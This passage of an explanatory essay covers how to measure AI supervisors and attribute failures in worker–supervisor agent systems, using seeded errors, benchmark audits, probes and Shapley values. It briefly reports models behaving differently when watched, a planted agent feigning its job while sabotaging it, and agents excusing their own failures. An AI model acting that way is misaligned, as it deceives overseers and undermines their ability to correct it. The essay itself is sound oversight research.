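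The airport data also indicate roughly how many seeds it takes to tell supervisors apart. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. It took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to sort people into rough groups. A reliability of 0.9, which would be better for decisions about an individual's job, took between 357 and 728. The number needed rose over the four years because average hit rates rose, and screeners who all score near the maximum are hard to tell apart. Hit rates may have risen because the screeners improved or because they came to know the images.

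Seeding can also change how well the supervisor performs. People are more likely to miss very rare targets, and airports project threat images partly to make targets less rare. A screener's catch rate may therefore be higher with the test images than without them. I don't know of evidence on whether the same holds for models.

### Planted errors for AI reviewers

Researchers now use the same method on AI systems that review scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The models had found nearly all of the errors in his first set, so he replaced them with subtler ones. The figure of 71 therefore depends heavily on which errors he planted, and he says he doesn't know how closely they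 resemble the errors in real papers.

Litvak also planted errors evenly across categories, although some types are probably more common than others in practice. This mismatch can distort an estimate of total errors. Suppose the refund supervisor catches 90% of wrong amounts but only 20% of forged receipts. If the owner plants equal numbers of each, the supervisor catches 55% of the planted errors overall. Suppose it also catches 49 real errors, of which 45 are wrong amounts and 4 are forgeries. Dividing 49 by 0.55 gives an estimate of about 89 real errors. Dividing each type by its own catch rate gives the correct total of 70, made up of 50 wrong amounts and 20 forgeries.

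Litvak suggests a correction of this second kind for estimating how common each type of error is in real papers. If reviewers catch a tenth of the errors of some type, the estimate would be ten times the number they find. He adds that the correction fails for types that no system can catch, since zero catches are compatible with any number of errors. In his test, seven planted errors were missed by every system. All seven were omissions, which he made by deleting information from the paper.

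The planted errors may also be faulty. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a model to generate errors, then checked 40 by hand and judged 33 to be valid errors, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. With this mix of planted errors, a reviewer that caught 80% of the valid ones and ignored the rest would score 66%.

It can also be unclear whether a reviewer caught a seed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 150 planted defects and an automatic scoring rule. A comment needs two points to count as a catch, and it gets three for giving the right line number and more for using the right words. So a comment about a different problem on the same line would count. *ProReviewer* (2026) has a stricter rule: the reviewer must mention the error among the weaknesses of the paper under review. The best system caught 27% of the errors,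 and it had identified some of the others in its log but left them out of the final review. Similarly, a refund supervisor might notice a discrepancy while reasoning and approve the refund anyway. The owner should count this as a miss, but it needs a different fix than a failure to notice the discrepancy.

Finally, planted errors measure only the catch rate, and a supervisor that stops every refund catches every planted error. In Litvak's test, the systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments, and he did not check how many of the extra comments were right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) addresses this by running each reviewer on clean copies of the papers as well as on copies with planted errors. The refund owner could likewise add refunds known to be correct and measure how often the supervisor stops them.

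### Two reviewers who work separately

The owner can also estimate the number of errors without planting any, by having two supervisors examine every refund without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose the first catches 80 errors, the second catches 70, and 56 of these are the same errors. The first supervisor caught 56 of the second's 70, or 80%. If the second supervisor's catches are a fair sample of all errors, then the first caught 80% of all errors, and its 80 catches imply that there were 100. In general,

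total errors = (first supervisor's catches × second supervisor's catches) / catches in common.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark the fish in one catch and see what share of a second catch has marks. In the refund example, the two supervisors found 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different errors, so the estimate implies that both missed another 6.

The estimate depends on the two supervisors missing errors independently. If they had 68 catches in common instead of 56, the formula would give 80 × 70/68, or about 82 errors. Together they found 82, so it would look as if they had missed none. But if there were really 100 errors, they missed 18. The second supervisor's catches weren't a fair sample of all the errors, because both supervisors tended to catch the easy ones and miss the hard ones. As a result, the first supervisor caught 97% of the errors the second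 caught, but only 80% of all errors.

Supervisors that specialise in different errors have the opposite effect. With only 50 catches in common, the formula gives 112. Shared misses are the more worrying problem for AI supervisors, since models' errors often coincide. Litvak's data can be used to check for this, because he planted the errors and knew how many there were. If the eleven systems he ranks had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error escaping all of them would have been under 2%, but seven did. This isn't very surprising, since some of the eleven are versions of the same model, but the formula would be just as wrong for anyone who used two versions of one model as supervisors.

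Most existing chains of supervisors can't supply the data the formula needs. If the second supervisor sees only the refunds that the first approved, the two can never catch the same bad refund. In Claude Code's chain, the slower classifier examines only the actions that the fast one flags. Both classifiers have therefore caught everything the slower one stops, and the formula would always imply that the fast one misses nothing.

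### Telling one component's lapse from the other's

The owner may already know how the two models normally perform and want to find out why harms have increased. Suppose the worker normally has an error rate of 5%, and the supervisor normally catches 80% of the worker's errors and raises no false alarms. Then either the worker's error rate rises to 10% or the supervisor's catch rate falls to 60%.

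| | Flags | Harms | Correct payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| Worker slips (*p* = 10%) | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Supervisor slips (*d* = 60%) | 3% | 2% | 95% |

The harm rate doubles in both cases, so it can't show which model got worse. The flag rate can, because it doubles when the worker gets worse and falls by a quarter when the supervisor does. If both get worse at once, flags rise to 6% and harms to 4%, a combination that neither change produces alone.

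Economists encountered this problem when studying partnerships. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin published a theorem about people who deal with each other repeatedly but see only noisy evidence of each other's behaviour. One of its conditions is pairwise identifiability, which roughly means that one person's lapse must change the probabilities of what everyone observes in a different way from another person's lapse.

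Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, explains the idea with two partners who each choose whether to work or shirk. Both then see a single result, good or bad. Shirking by either partner makes a good result less likely by the same amount, so a bad result is equally strong evidence against both. In a second version, each partner has a separate result that depends only on that partner's effort, so the partners can tell who has probably been shirking.

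Wolitzky calculates how much partners lose when they see only a single joint result instead of separate ones. If both work, each gets a payoff of 2 per period, and a partner who shirks saves effort worth 1. Let *g* be the chance of a good result when both work and *b* the chance when one shirks. With a single result, the only way to discourage shirking is to make both partners worse off after bad results, even though these sometimes happen when both have worked. If the partners always treat each other alike, each can get at most 2 − (1 − *g*)/(*g* − *b*), however patient they are. With *g* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6, this is about 1.67. With separate results, a partner with a bad result can transfer some payoff to the other instead, and sufficiently patient partners can each get the full 2. An owner who can't tell which of two models performed badly is in a similar position to partners with a single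 result, and may have to replace or retrain both.

The formal condition uses a table of probabilities for each component. Each row represents one thing the component might do and lists the probability of every observation when the other component behaves normally. The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be produced by scaling and adding the others. In Wolitzky's statement, two components are pairwise identifiable if the rank of their combined table equals the sum of their separate ranks minus one. One is subtracted because both tables contain the row for normal behaviour.

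If the owner sees only harms, the worker's rows are (1%, 99%) and (2%, 98%), and the supervisor's rows are the same. Each table has rank 2, so the combined table would need rank 3, but it has only two different rows, so the condition fails. If the owner also sees flags, the rows are those in the table above. None of the three rows is a linear combination of the other two, so the rank is 3 and the condition holds.

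This depends on someone checking the flags. Suppose the supervisor's catch rate falls to 60% and it also starts to stop about 5% of correct refunds. Correct flags then make up 3% of all refunds and false alarms about another 5%, so flags total about 8% and harms are 2%. The owner would see the same rates if the worker had become worse and the supervisor hadn't changed. An owner who didn't check the flags would therefore blame the worker for the supervisor's decline.

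Identifiability also assumes an unlimited number of observations. Over 1,000 refunds, the owner would expect about 80 flags if the worker had gotten worse and 30 if the supervisor had, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. Over 50 refunds, the owner would expect about four flags in the first case and one or two in the second, and chance could easily hide the difference.

### Errors that the supervisor deters

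So far *p* has been a fixed property of the worker, but a worker may make fewer errors because it has a supervisor. Suppose that in 1,000 refunds the worker makes 100 errors without a supervisor and 40 when told that a supervisor is checking. The supervisor catches 20 of the 40, so harms fall from 100 to 20. The supervisor has prevented 80 harms, 60 by changing the worker's behaviour and 20 by catching errors.

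The owner's records would show 20 catches and 20 harms, which give an error rate of 4% and a catch rate of 50%. If the owner checked every flag and found every harm, both rates would be correct for a watched worker. But the owner might still conclude that removing the supervisor would raise harms from 20 to 40, when it would raise them to 100.

To separate the two effects, the owner could switch the supervisor off twice, once in secret and once after telling the worker. In the secret period the worker would still make 40 errors, and all 40 would get through, instead of the 20 that get through with the supervisor on. That increase of 20 measures catching. In the announced period the worker would make 100 errors, and the increase from 40 to 100 measures deterrence. The experiment would be expensive if wrong refunds cost real money. The distinction may matter in practice, because there is evidence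 that models behave differently when they believe someone is watching.

The split between 60 and 20 follows the order of events. You could also argue that a supervisor with a 50% catch rate would have stopped half of the original 100 errors anyway, so catching accounts for 50 and the change in behaviour for only 30. I think the first split describes the actual run better, but neither is the only correct way to divide the 80, because the two effects overlap.

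Supervision could also make a worker more careless. If the worker relies on the supervisor and makes 150 errors instead of 100, a supervisor that catches 80% stops 120 and lets 30 through. Its records show 120 catches, but it has reduced harms by only 70, from 100 to 30.

### When the best supervisors watch the best workers

Comparing harm rates across several refund desks is a poor way to judge the desks' supervisors if the owner assigned them according to how good the workers are.

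*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) gives a reason an owner might do so. In its economic model, workers choose how much effort to put in, and a supervisor spends resources on measuring their combined output more precisely. Better workers have a lower cost of effort, and better supervisors have a lower cost of monitoring. More precise measurement lets the owner reward effort more strongly and employ a larger team. These benefits are larger when the workers are good, so Ray finds it efficient to match the best supervisors with the best workers.

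In one case of his profit formula, where the noise in measuring output grows with the cube of the team's size, halving the workers' cost of effort multiplies profit by four, and cutting the supervisor's cost of monitoring to a quarter doubles it. If the team with the weaker workers and weaker supervisor earns a profit of 1, the team with the better workers and better supervisor earns 8, for a total of 9. Swapping the supervisors gives the better workers' team a profit of 4 and the weaker workers' team a profit of 2, for a total of 6.

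This is pure theory, and Ray's supervisor measures output instead of stopping errors. Ray doesn't discuss how the matching affects attribution. But if owners match this way, they create a confounder, a difference between the desks that affects the harm rate and correlates with supervisor quality.

Suppose one desk has a worker with an error rate of 2% and a supervisor that catches 90% of errors, so its harm rate is 0.2%. A second desk has a worker with an error rate of 10% and a supervisor that catches 50%, so its harm rate is 5%. The better supervisor accounts for only part of the difference of 4.8 percentage points. Moving it to the second desk would reduce the harm rate there from 5% to 1%, and putting the weaker supervisor at the first desk would raise the rate there from 0.2% to 1%. The harm rates alone don't even show that the supervisors differ, because the same two rates would result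 if both supervisors caught 50% of errors and the first worker had an error rate of 0.4%.

If the owner instead pairs the better supervisor with the worse worker, both desks have a harm rate of 1%. The supervisors then look equally good, even though one catches 90% of errors and the other 50%.

Checked flags let the owner calculate *p* and *d* separately for each desk. But the catch rates may still not be comparable. An excellent supervisor may catch few of a good worker's mistakes because they are subtle, while a mediocre supervisor catches most of a poor worker's obvious ones. The owner could compare the supervisors more fairly by swapping them between desks or giving both the same seeded errors.

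## How accurately people and models find the responsible component from records

Rates of flags, harms and caught seeds become informative only over many runs. After a single failure, the principal has only the trace, and someone has to read it to find the responsible component. Researchers have tested how well people do this and how well a judge does, where a judge is a language model that reads the trace and names the responsible component or step. A judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with the labels that human annotators chose, so it matters how much the annotators agree with each other.

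### How far people agree

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. Of these runs, 126 came from systems that an algorithm had assembled, each for a different question, and 58 came from Magentic-One. Three experts divided the runs among themselves and labeled the component responsible for each failure. Each expert marked 15–30% of their labels as uncertain. The experts settled those labels by discussion and then checked one another's work.

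The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per failure. They spent some of their time repeating what the agents had done. For example, if a browsing agent found no answer, an annotator had to visit the same websites to check whether the answer was there.

The experts settled doubtful cases together, so the finished labels don't show how often they would have agreed independently. Chen and colleagues measured independent agreement on the 220 failures in TraceElephant using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. These annotators had full traces, so missing records can't explain all of their disagreement.

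In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found more disagreement between annotators. They hired three annotators after interviews and a trial task, and gave them 289 traces. The annotators worked separately and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with TraceElephant's, because its annotators each had to choose a single step.

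In and colleagues argue that several attributions of the same failure can be valid. In their example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code. The two will fault different steps, and each is right given their view of how the task should have gone. In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many of three annotators marked them, instead of choosing one label. A developer would begin with the steps that all three marked.

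This argument seems right for many failures. The Who&When and TraceElephant rules, for example, attribute the same wrong refund to different components. But some disagreements are mistakes, such as when an annotator overlooks a tool result. The annotators in this study also wrote down what the agent should have done at each faulty step, which helps distinguish mistakes from disagreements where both annotators could be right. More careful reading will settle a disagreement if one annotator misread the log, but not if the two describe different workable plans.

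In and colleagues also conclude that judges do badly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accept only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered the annotators' different attributions well. However, a judge that is allowed several guesses and has several acceptable answers to match will match more often, even if it is no better at finding errors. An owner who has time to fix only one component still needs to know which guess to trust.

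### What judges scored

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a judge to find the mistake in a trace: reading the whole trace at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step where the mistake occurred. On the long Magentic-One traces, the best accuracy for identifying the step was only 8.8%.

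When Chen and colleagues later tried halving, it was one of the weaker methods and found the right step 13% of the time. One likely reason is that the judge can't recover from choosing the wrong half. Finding one step among 32 takes five choices, so a judge that picks the correct half 80% of the time will find the step 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Scores on TraceElephant are higher. Chen and colleagues' best method for a fixed trace lets the judge search through the files as a programmer would. When given the correct answer to the task, the judge named the responsible component in 65.9% of failures and the step in 30.3%. Without it, these figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. The lower figures are probably closer to what an owner could expect, since owners often use an agent because they don't know the answer.

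They then removed parts of the trace. The inputs are what each component received, and the metadata describes the system and its agents' instructions and tools.

| What the judge could read | Component found | Step found |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

This is better evidence for the value of full records than comparing TraceElephant with Who&When, because the two differ in their failures, labelling rules and judges. It also fits the earlier example of the worker that searched for the wrong company.

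A judge may also miss errors that no single message reveals. For example, the worker and the supervisor may each assume that the other has checked the order record, while each one's messages look reasonable on their own. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) address this in *VerifyMAS* by having the judge look for errors before deciding which agent made them. For each error type on a list, the judge decides whether the whole trace supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that some agent made that error. It names an agent only when the trace supports the claim. They report that this method improves several models' results on Who&When and on Aegis, another benchmark.

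### Scores that don't require reading the run

Two audits from 2026 tested whether a high score shows that a judge has understood the failure.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, ran agents on τ-bench, a simulated airline and retail help desk. On three groups of failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. The rule did well because most of these agents failed by stopping or handing the customer to a human while the task was still possible. No step had made failure inevitable in these cases, so by convention the label goes to the step where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that the researchers could verify by replay, and on verified failures the rule was right about as often as a random guess.

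Some of the judges' errors on these runs were disagreements about which step should count as responsible. One judge found the labelled step 41% of the time in one group of runs and 5% in another, because it tended to name an earlier cause. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to name the step where the system gave up, its accuracy rose to 85% in the first group and 31% in the second.

They propose that researchers report how much a judge gains over position alone:

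gain = judge's accuracy − accuracy of the best positional rule.

Each rule always names the first, middle or last step. To keep the comparison fair, the best rule is chosen on half of the runs and scored on the other half. A judge that had only learned where labels tend to fall would have a gain of about zero.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for wording that gives errors away. In one benchmark they examined, Who&When Pro, the creators inserted an error into each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step from its words alone and picks the highest-scoring step. In one inserted error, an agent says that a book is ready to be put away although it hasn't found the book. Recognizing this as wrong requires the earlier steps, which the classifier can't use. It still found the inserted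 error in all 311 runs of one system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another, apparently because the inserted errors are worded differently from the rest of the run.

In the smaller set, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, which had no such training. The training had mostly taught the judges to find where the reasoning stopped, and their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. The untrained judges lost at most 9 points.

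A benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors can also hide large differences. On AFTraj, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a word classifier and a probe (a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations as the model processes the trace).

| Method | 108 inserted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |
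| Probe | 78% | 31% | 62% |

GPT-4.1 and the word classifier are equally accurate overall, but GPT-4.1 is right more than twice as often on natural failures. The type of task may explain part of this difference, because all the coding failures were inserted and most of the natural failures came from other tasks.

The choice of score can affect results as much as the choice of failures. On Aegis, several agents can be at fault in one run. A rule that accuses every agent scores 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, nearly the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. On a measure that gives credit only for naming the exact set of agents at fault, the rule scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

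### What survives, and the newest results

The audits give little reason to doubt results on Who&When, except its earliest scores. Its failures arose naturally, so they lack the giveaways of inserted errors. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the best positional rule finds the labelled step in 16% of the failures from algorithm-built systems and 12% of those from Magentic-One. The original best score on Magentic-One, 8.8%, is therefore worse than that of always naming the last step. But the best published results they found are 52% and 28%, or 36 and 16 points above the positional rules.

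Removing the inputs and metadata from TraceElephant's traces lowered the judge's step accuracy by 13 points. The removal doesn't change any step's position, so a judge that relied only on position would have been just as accurate. The drop therefore suggests that the judge was using the content of the trace.

Newer models do better even with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on finding the mistake in Who&When traces.

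| Judge | Algorithm-built: agent | Algorithm-built: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

These are large improvements on 14.2%, but the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 failures. With 28 failures, a score of 39% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 24% to 58%, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is more accurate. The dataset has also been public since 2025, so some of these models may have seen its labels in training.

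The agent scores also need a baseline. If one component causes most of a system's failures, a judge can score well by naming it every time. In a system with just a worker and a supervisor, a random guess is right half the time. Accuracies of 57–82% on larger teams suggest that judges could do better than that, but they don't show how much better in a two-component system such as a refund desk.

### Asking the components themselves

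The owner could ask the worker and the supervisor what went wrong instead of using an outside judge. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with larger teams. A separate model first lists the components where the failure could have begun, including any hardware and people. Each agent then privately reviews its own and the others' conduct and votes for one or more suspects. The method attributes the failure to the component with the most votes. In a longer version, the agents also read a summary of everyone's reviews and question one another before they vote.

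The researchers tested both versions on 121 Who&When failures, a simulated children's rehabilitation clinic and a team of twelve trading agents. They had inserted the faults in the clinic and the trading team themselves. For comparison, they had one model read the whole record and give its own answer.

| Test | Model | Single judge | Private votes | Votes after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 55% | 58% |
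| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 41% | 48% | 54% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36% | 50% | 50% |
| Clinic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17% | 63% | 42% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 120B | 32% | 47% | 29% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 20B | 13% | 31% | 19% |
| Trading | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 85% | 67% |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 120B | 33% | 83% | 48% |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 20B | 40% | 67% | 50% |

Private votes beat the single judge in all nine rows, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Votes after discussion beat the single judge in eight rows. Compared with private votes, discussion lowered accuracy in every clinic and trading test and made no significant difference on Who&When.

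Discussion can make attribution less accurate, as it did in the trading team. The team's data feed included financial results from after the simulated date, an oddity that did no harm. Most agents noticed this in their private reviews but voted for the component they considered more serious, which was usually the responsible one. After reading that their peers had also noticed the oddity, many kept the responsible component on their ballot and added the analyst who had used the feed. The analyst then received at least as many votes as the responsible component. Reading the shared reviews alone cut accuracy by 49 points for two of the three models. Accuracy partly recovered when the agents then questioned one another, but never fully.

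The comparison with the single judge is less convincing than the comparison between the two kinds of vote. The final tally uses the answer key to determine how many components to name. The single judge returns its own list, which is marked wrong if it includes even one innocent component. The single judge was also a weak baseline. It scored 31–41% on the Who&When cases, which mostly involve three agents, and naming one agent at random would be right about 36% of the time. In the clinic and trading tests, private voting processed 5 to 23 times as much text as the single judge, and some of that processing could have been used to run several independent judges.

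None of this affects the finding about discussion, because both kinds of vote went through the same tally.

Nearly every method did poorly on one inserted fault. In some runs, the trading team had a researcher agent that appeared to argue for an investment, as assigned, while undermining the case. Votes after discussion identified this agent in 3 of 51 runs, and the single judge did barely better. Asking the components which of them is at fault is therefore least useful when one is pretending to do its job.

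### When a component explains its own failure

People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on character or ability, a pattern psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether language models do the same.

Li and colleagues had a model write 200 traces of failures that could plausibly be the fault of the agent or of something outside it, such as vague instructions. The agent was working for a human in half of the traces and for a planner model in the other half. They showed each trace to the same model twice, with one prompt casting the model as the agent that had acted and the other casting it as an outside auditor. Each time, the model had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

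The models' verdicts differed between the agent's role and the auditor's in 6–39% of cases, depending on the model and the type of trace. Inconsistent answering could cause some of these changes, but they should then go equally often in both directions. With two agents, the models excused the agent when in its role and faulted it as an auditor in 23–31% of cases, and did the reverse in 3–10%. The role therefore affected the verdicts, though less than the total number of changes suggests.

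The finding that agents excuse themselves seems to conflict with the success of private votes. This may be partly because Li and colleagues wrote their traces to have no right answer, so that an agent's role could affect its judgement. Most failures in the private-vote experiment had a labelled culprit and evidence pointing to it.

Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, however. Li and colleagues also tested models on failures with a known cause. One stage retrieved documents and another used them to answer a question, so a wrong answer was the second stage's fault only if it had received the right documents. Three models still changed their verdict in 18–53% of cases when their assigned role changed. The prompts in this experiment told the models to act as a defensive worker or a critical observer, which encourages slanted answers, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

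The number of voters probably matters more. In a team of twelve with one culprit, eleven votes come from innocent agents. If all twelve tend to blame others, those eleven are right to do so, and the tally loses only the culprit's vote. The two findings are then compatible, because the vote count can be informative even if each agent's account is biased. A more direct test would compare how often the culprit votes for itself with how often the other agents vote for it.

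This explanation implies that voting would work poorly at the refund desk, where there are only two models and the culprit casts half of the votes. If the worker and the supervisor blame each other, the vote is tied and tells the owner nothing. The owner could still ask each model separately, before either has read the other's account, and check which account fits the tool calls.

### Reading a judge's internal activations

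Besides testing commercial models, Zheng and colleagues studied whether small models contain information about the responsible step that they don't express when asked. They gave Who&When traces to seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model reads a trace, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last word of every step. They then trained a probe on traces with known answers to score how likely each step was to be the labelled mistake. For a new trace, the probe's answer is the step with the highest score.

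Probes beat prompting on step accuracy in every model tested. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the algorithm-built systems, the probe found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The best probe came close to the commercial models in the earlier table, though no probe exceeded 29% on Magentic-One traces.

Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between the information inside a model and the answer it gives. They tried to close the gap with a method they call grafting. They looked for attention heads, small parts of the model that pass information between words, whose attention tended to fall on the mistaken step. They then steered the model's answer towards the step those heads attended to most. With grafting, the Qwen model found the mistaken step 30.2% of the time.

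It seems well supported that the activations contain the information, but the experiment doesn't show that the model knows it. The probe was trained on labelled traces and the prompted model had none, so some of the probe's advantage may come from learning the annotators' habits, such as where in a run they tend to place the label. The researchers trained two probes per layer and don't explain how they chose which one to report. If they picked the best of several dozen by its score on the 63 test failures, that score would be too high. A classifier trained on the words alone, like the one Xu and Gao used, would be a useful control. Xu and Gao's probe is another reason for caution, since it beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but did much worse than GPT-4.1 on natural failures.

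Even a perfect probe would measure only the judge's activations. The judge took no part in the failed run and reads the same transcript a person could. Its activations can help an owner interpret that transcript better, but they don't record what the worker or the supervisor computed during the run.

Naagarajan and Streif recorded an agent's activations just before each action and measured how far they were from the average in successful runs. They scored each run by its largest distance at any step. A randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one 79% of the time, compared with 64% for a score based on transcript length.

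This helps show that a run failed, but is much less useful for showing where. In the three groups of runs where naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time, naming the step with the largest distance was right only 12–53% of the time. If 5% of runs fail and the owner accepts alarms on 10% of good runs, three out of four alarms will also be false. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should review first. An owner who rents the worker and the supervisor from a vendor usually can't do even that, because the vendor doesn't give customers access to the activations.

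## Swapping components and replaying runs to measure contribution

A trace shows what the worker and the supervisor did, but not how the run would have gone if one of them had acted differently. An experiment can test this. The owner of the refund desk can swap one model for another and compare success rates over many refunds. For a single failed run, the owner can replay it by restoring an earlier state, changing one action and letting the worker continue.

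### Swapping the worker and the supervisor

Suppose the shop buys a new worker and a new supervisor, and tests all four combinations of old and new on similar complaints. The table gives invented figures for the share of complaints that each combination handles correctly.

| | Old supervisor | New supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Old worker** | 60% | 70% |
| **New worker** | 80% | 82% |

Together the new models add 22 points, but how much each one adds depends on the model it is paired with. The new worker adds 20 points with the old supervisor and 12 with the new one. The new supervisor adds 10 points with the old worker and 2 with the new one. If the owner credits each new model with what it adds to the old system, the credits sum to 30. If the owner instead swaps each new model back for the old one and counts the points lost, they sum to 14.

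The Shapley value is a component's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the components could be added. With two components there are two orders, so

worker's share = (20 + 12)/2 = 16 points,

supervisor's share = (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points.

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, Shapley values always sum to the total gain, here 22, so an owner could use them to divide a bonus or a bill.

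The interaction measures how far the two upgrades help or hinder each other:

82 − 80 − 70 + 60 = −8 points.

Together, the two upgrades gain 8 points less than the sum of their separate gains, and the Shapley value subtracts half of this shortfall from each model's credit. Most of the shortfall is unsurprising, because a better worker leaves fewer errors to catch. The new supervisor cuts the old worker's failures by a quarter, from 40% to 30%. If it also cut the new worker's failures by a quarter, they would fall from 20% to 15%, and the shortfall would be 5 points. They actually fall only to 18%, so the new worker's remaining mistakes seem to be harder for this supervisor to prevent.

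Detecting differences this small takes a lot of data. If each combination handles its own set of 100 complaints, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points for each share and 17 for the interaction. The owner could be confident that the new worker helped, but not that the new supervisor did. Reducing the margin on the interaction to 4 points would take about 1,800 complaints per combination, or fewer if all four combinations handle the same complaints.

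### How the baseline changes the shares

The figures of 16 and 6 measure the new models against the old ones. Suppose the owner instead compares the new supervisor with having no supervisor. If the old worker alone succeeds 45% of the time and the new worker alone 75%, the worker's share becomes the average of 30 and 12, or 21 points, and the supervisor's becomes the average of 25 and 7, or 16. The supervisor's part of the total gain rises from 27% to 43%, although the shop is running the same system, which still succeeds 82% of the time.

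It is natural to use the old supervisor as the baseline when judging the upgrade, and no supervisor when judging supervision itself. For an owner deciding only whether to keep the supervisor, the relevant number is the 7 points the shop would lose by removing it now, because the Shapley share of 16 also counts what the supervisor would have done for a worker the shop no longer uses.

A baseline can also make a useless component look essential. If the payment tool requires the supervisor's approval, removing the supervisor stops every refund, including the correct ones. A supervisor that approves everything would then get a lot of credit only because the tool requires its approval.

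Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, found a similar effect in teams that planned tasks in a Minecraft-based test. They either removed an agent or kept its role and changed the underlying model, then measured how evenly credit was spread, from 0 (one agent gets all of it) to 1 (all agents get the same). In teams led by an orchestrator, the score was 0.58 with removal, which concentrated credit on indispensable roles such as the orchestrator, and 0.93 with replacement. Removal mostly measures whether the team can work without the role, while replacement measures how much it matters which model fills it. Replacement is therefore closer to what the owner of a refund desk needs to know when choosing between vendors.

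Lu and colleagues found that asking a language model to predict the effect of the removal is no substitute for running the experiment, although it takes less compute. The predictions disagreed with the real outcome in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4's predictions were no more accurate than those of the smaller GPT-5-mini.

The credit a component gets also depends on which outcome is measured. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues audited, some agents made the diagnoses more accurate but lowered the team's ethics scores. Similarly, a strict supervisor at the refund desk might get positive credit when the measure is money saved and negative credit when it is how fairly customers are treated.

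### Swaps in working systems

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-by-two test of a system with an orchestrator and three workers that search the web, write code and read files. All four are copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers switched this reasoning on or off separately for the orchestrator and the workers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require tools, and on AIME, a mathematics competition.

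| Reasoning switched on for | GAIA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12.7 | 20 |
| Workers only | 15.8 | 25 |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0 | 55 |
| Both | 24.8 | 55 |

On GAIA, the orchestrator's reasoning has a Shapley share of about 9.7 points and the workers' reasoning about 2.5. On AIME, the shares are 32.5 and 2.5. The orchestrator's AIME share is too large to be chance, but the workers' share could easily be. The AIME scores are consistent with a set of 60 questions, in which 2.5 points amount to one or two questions.

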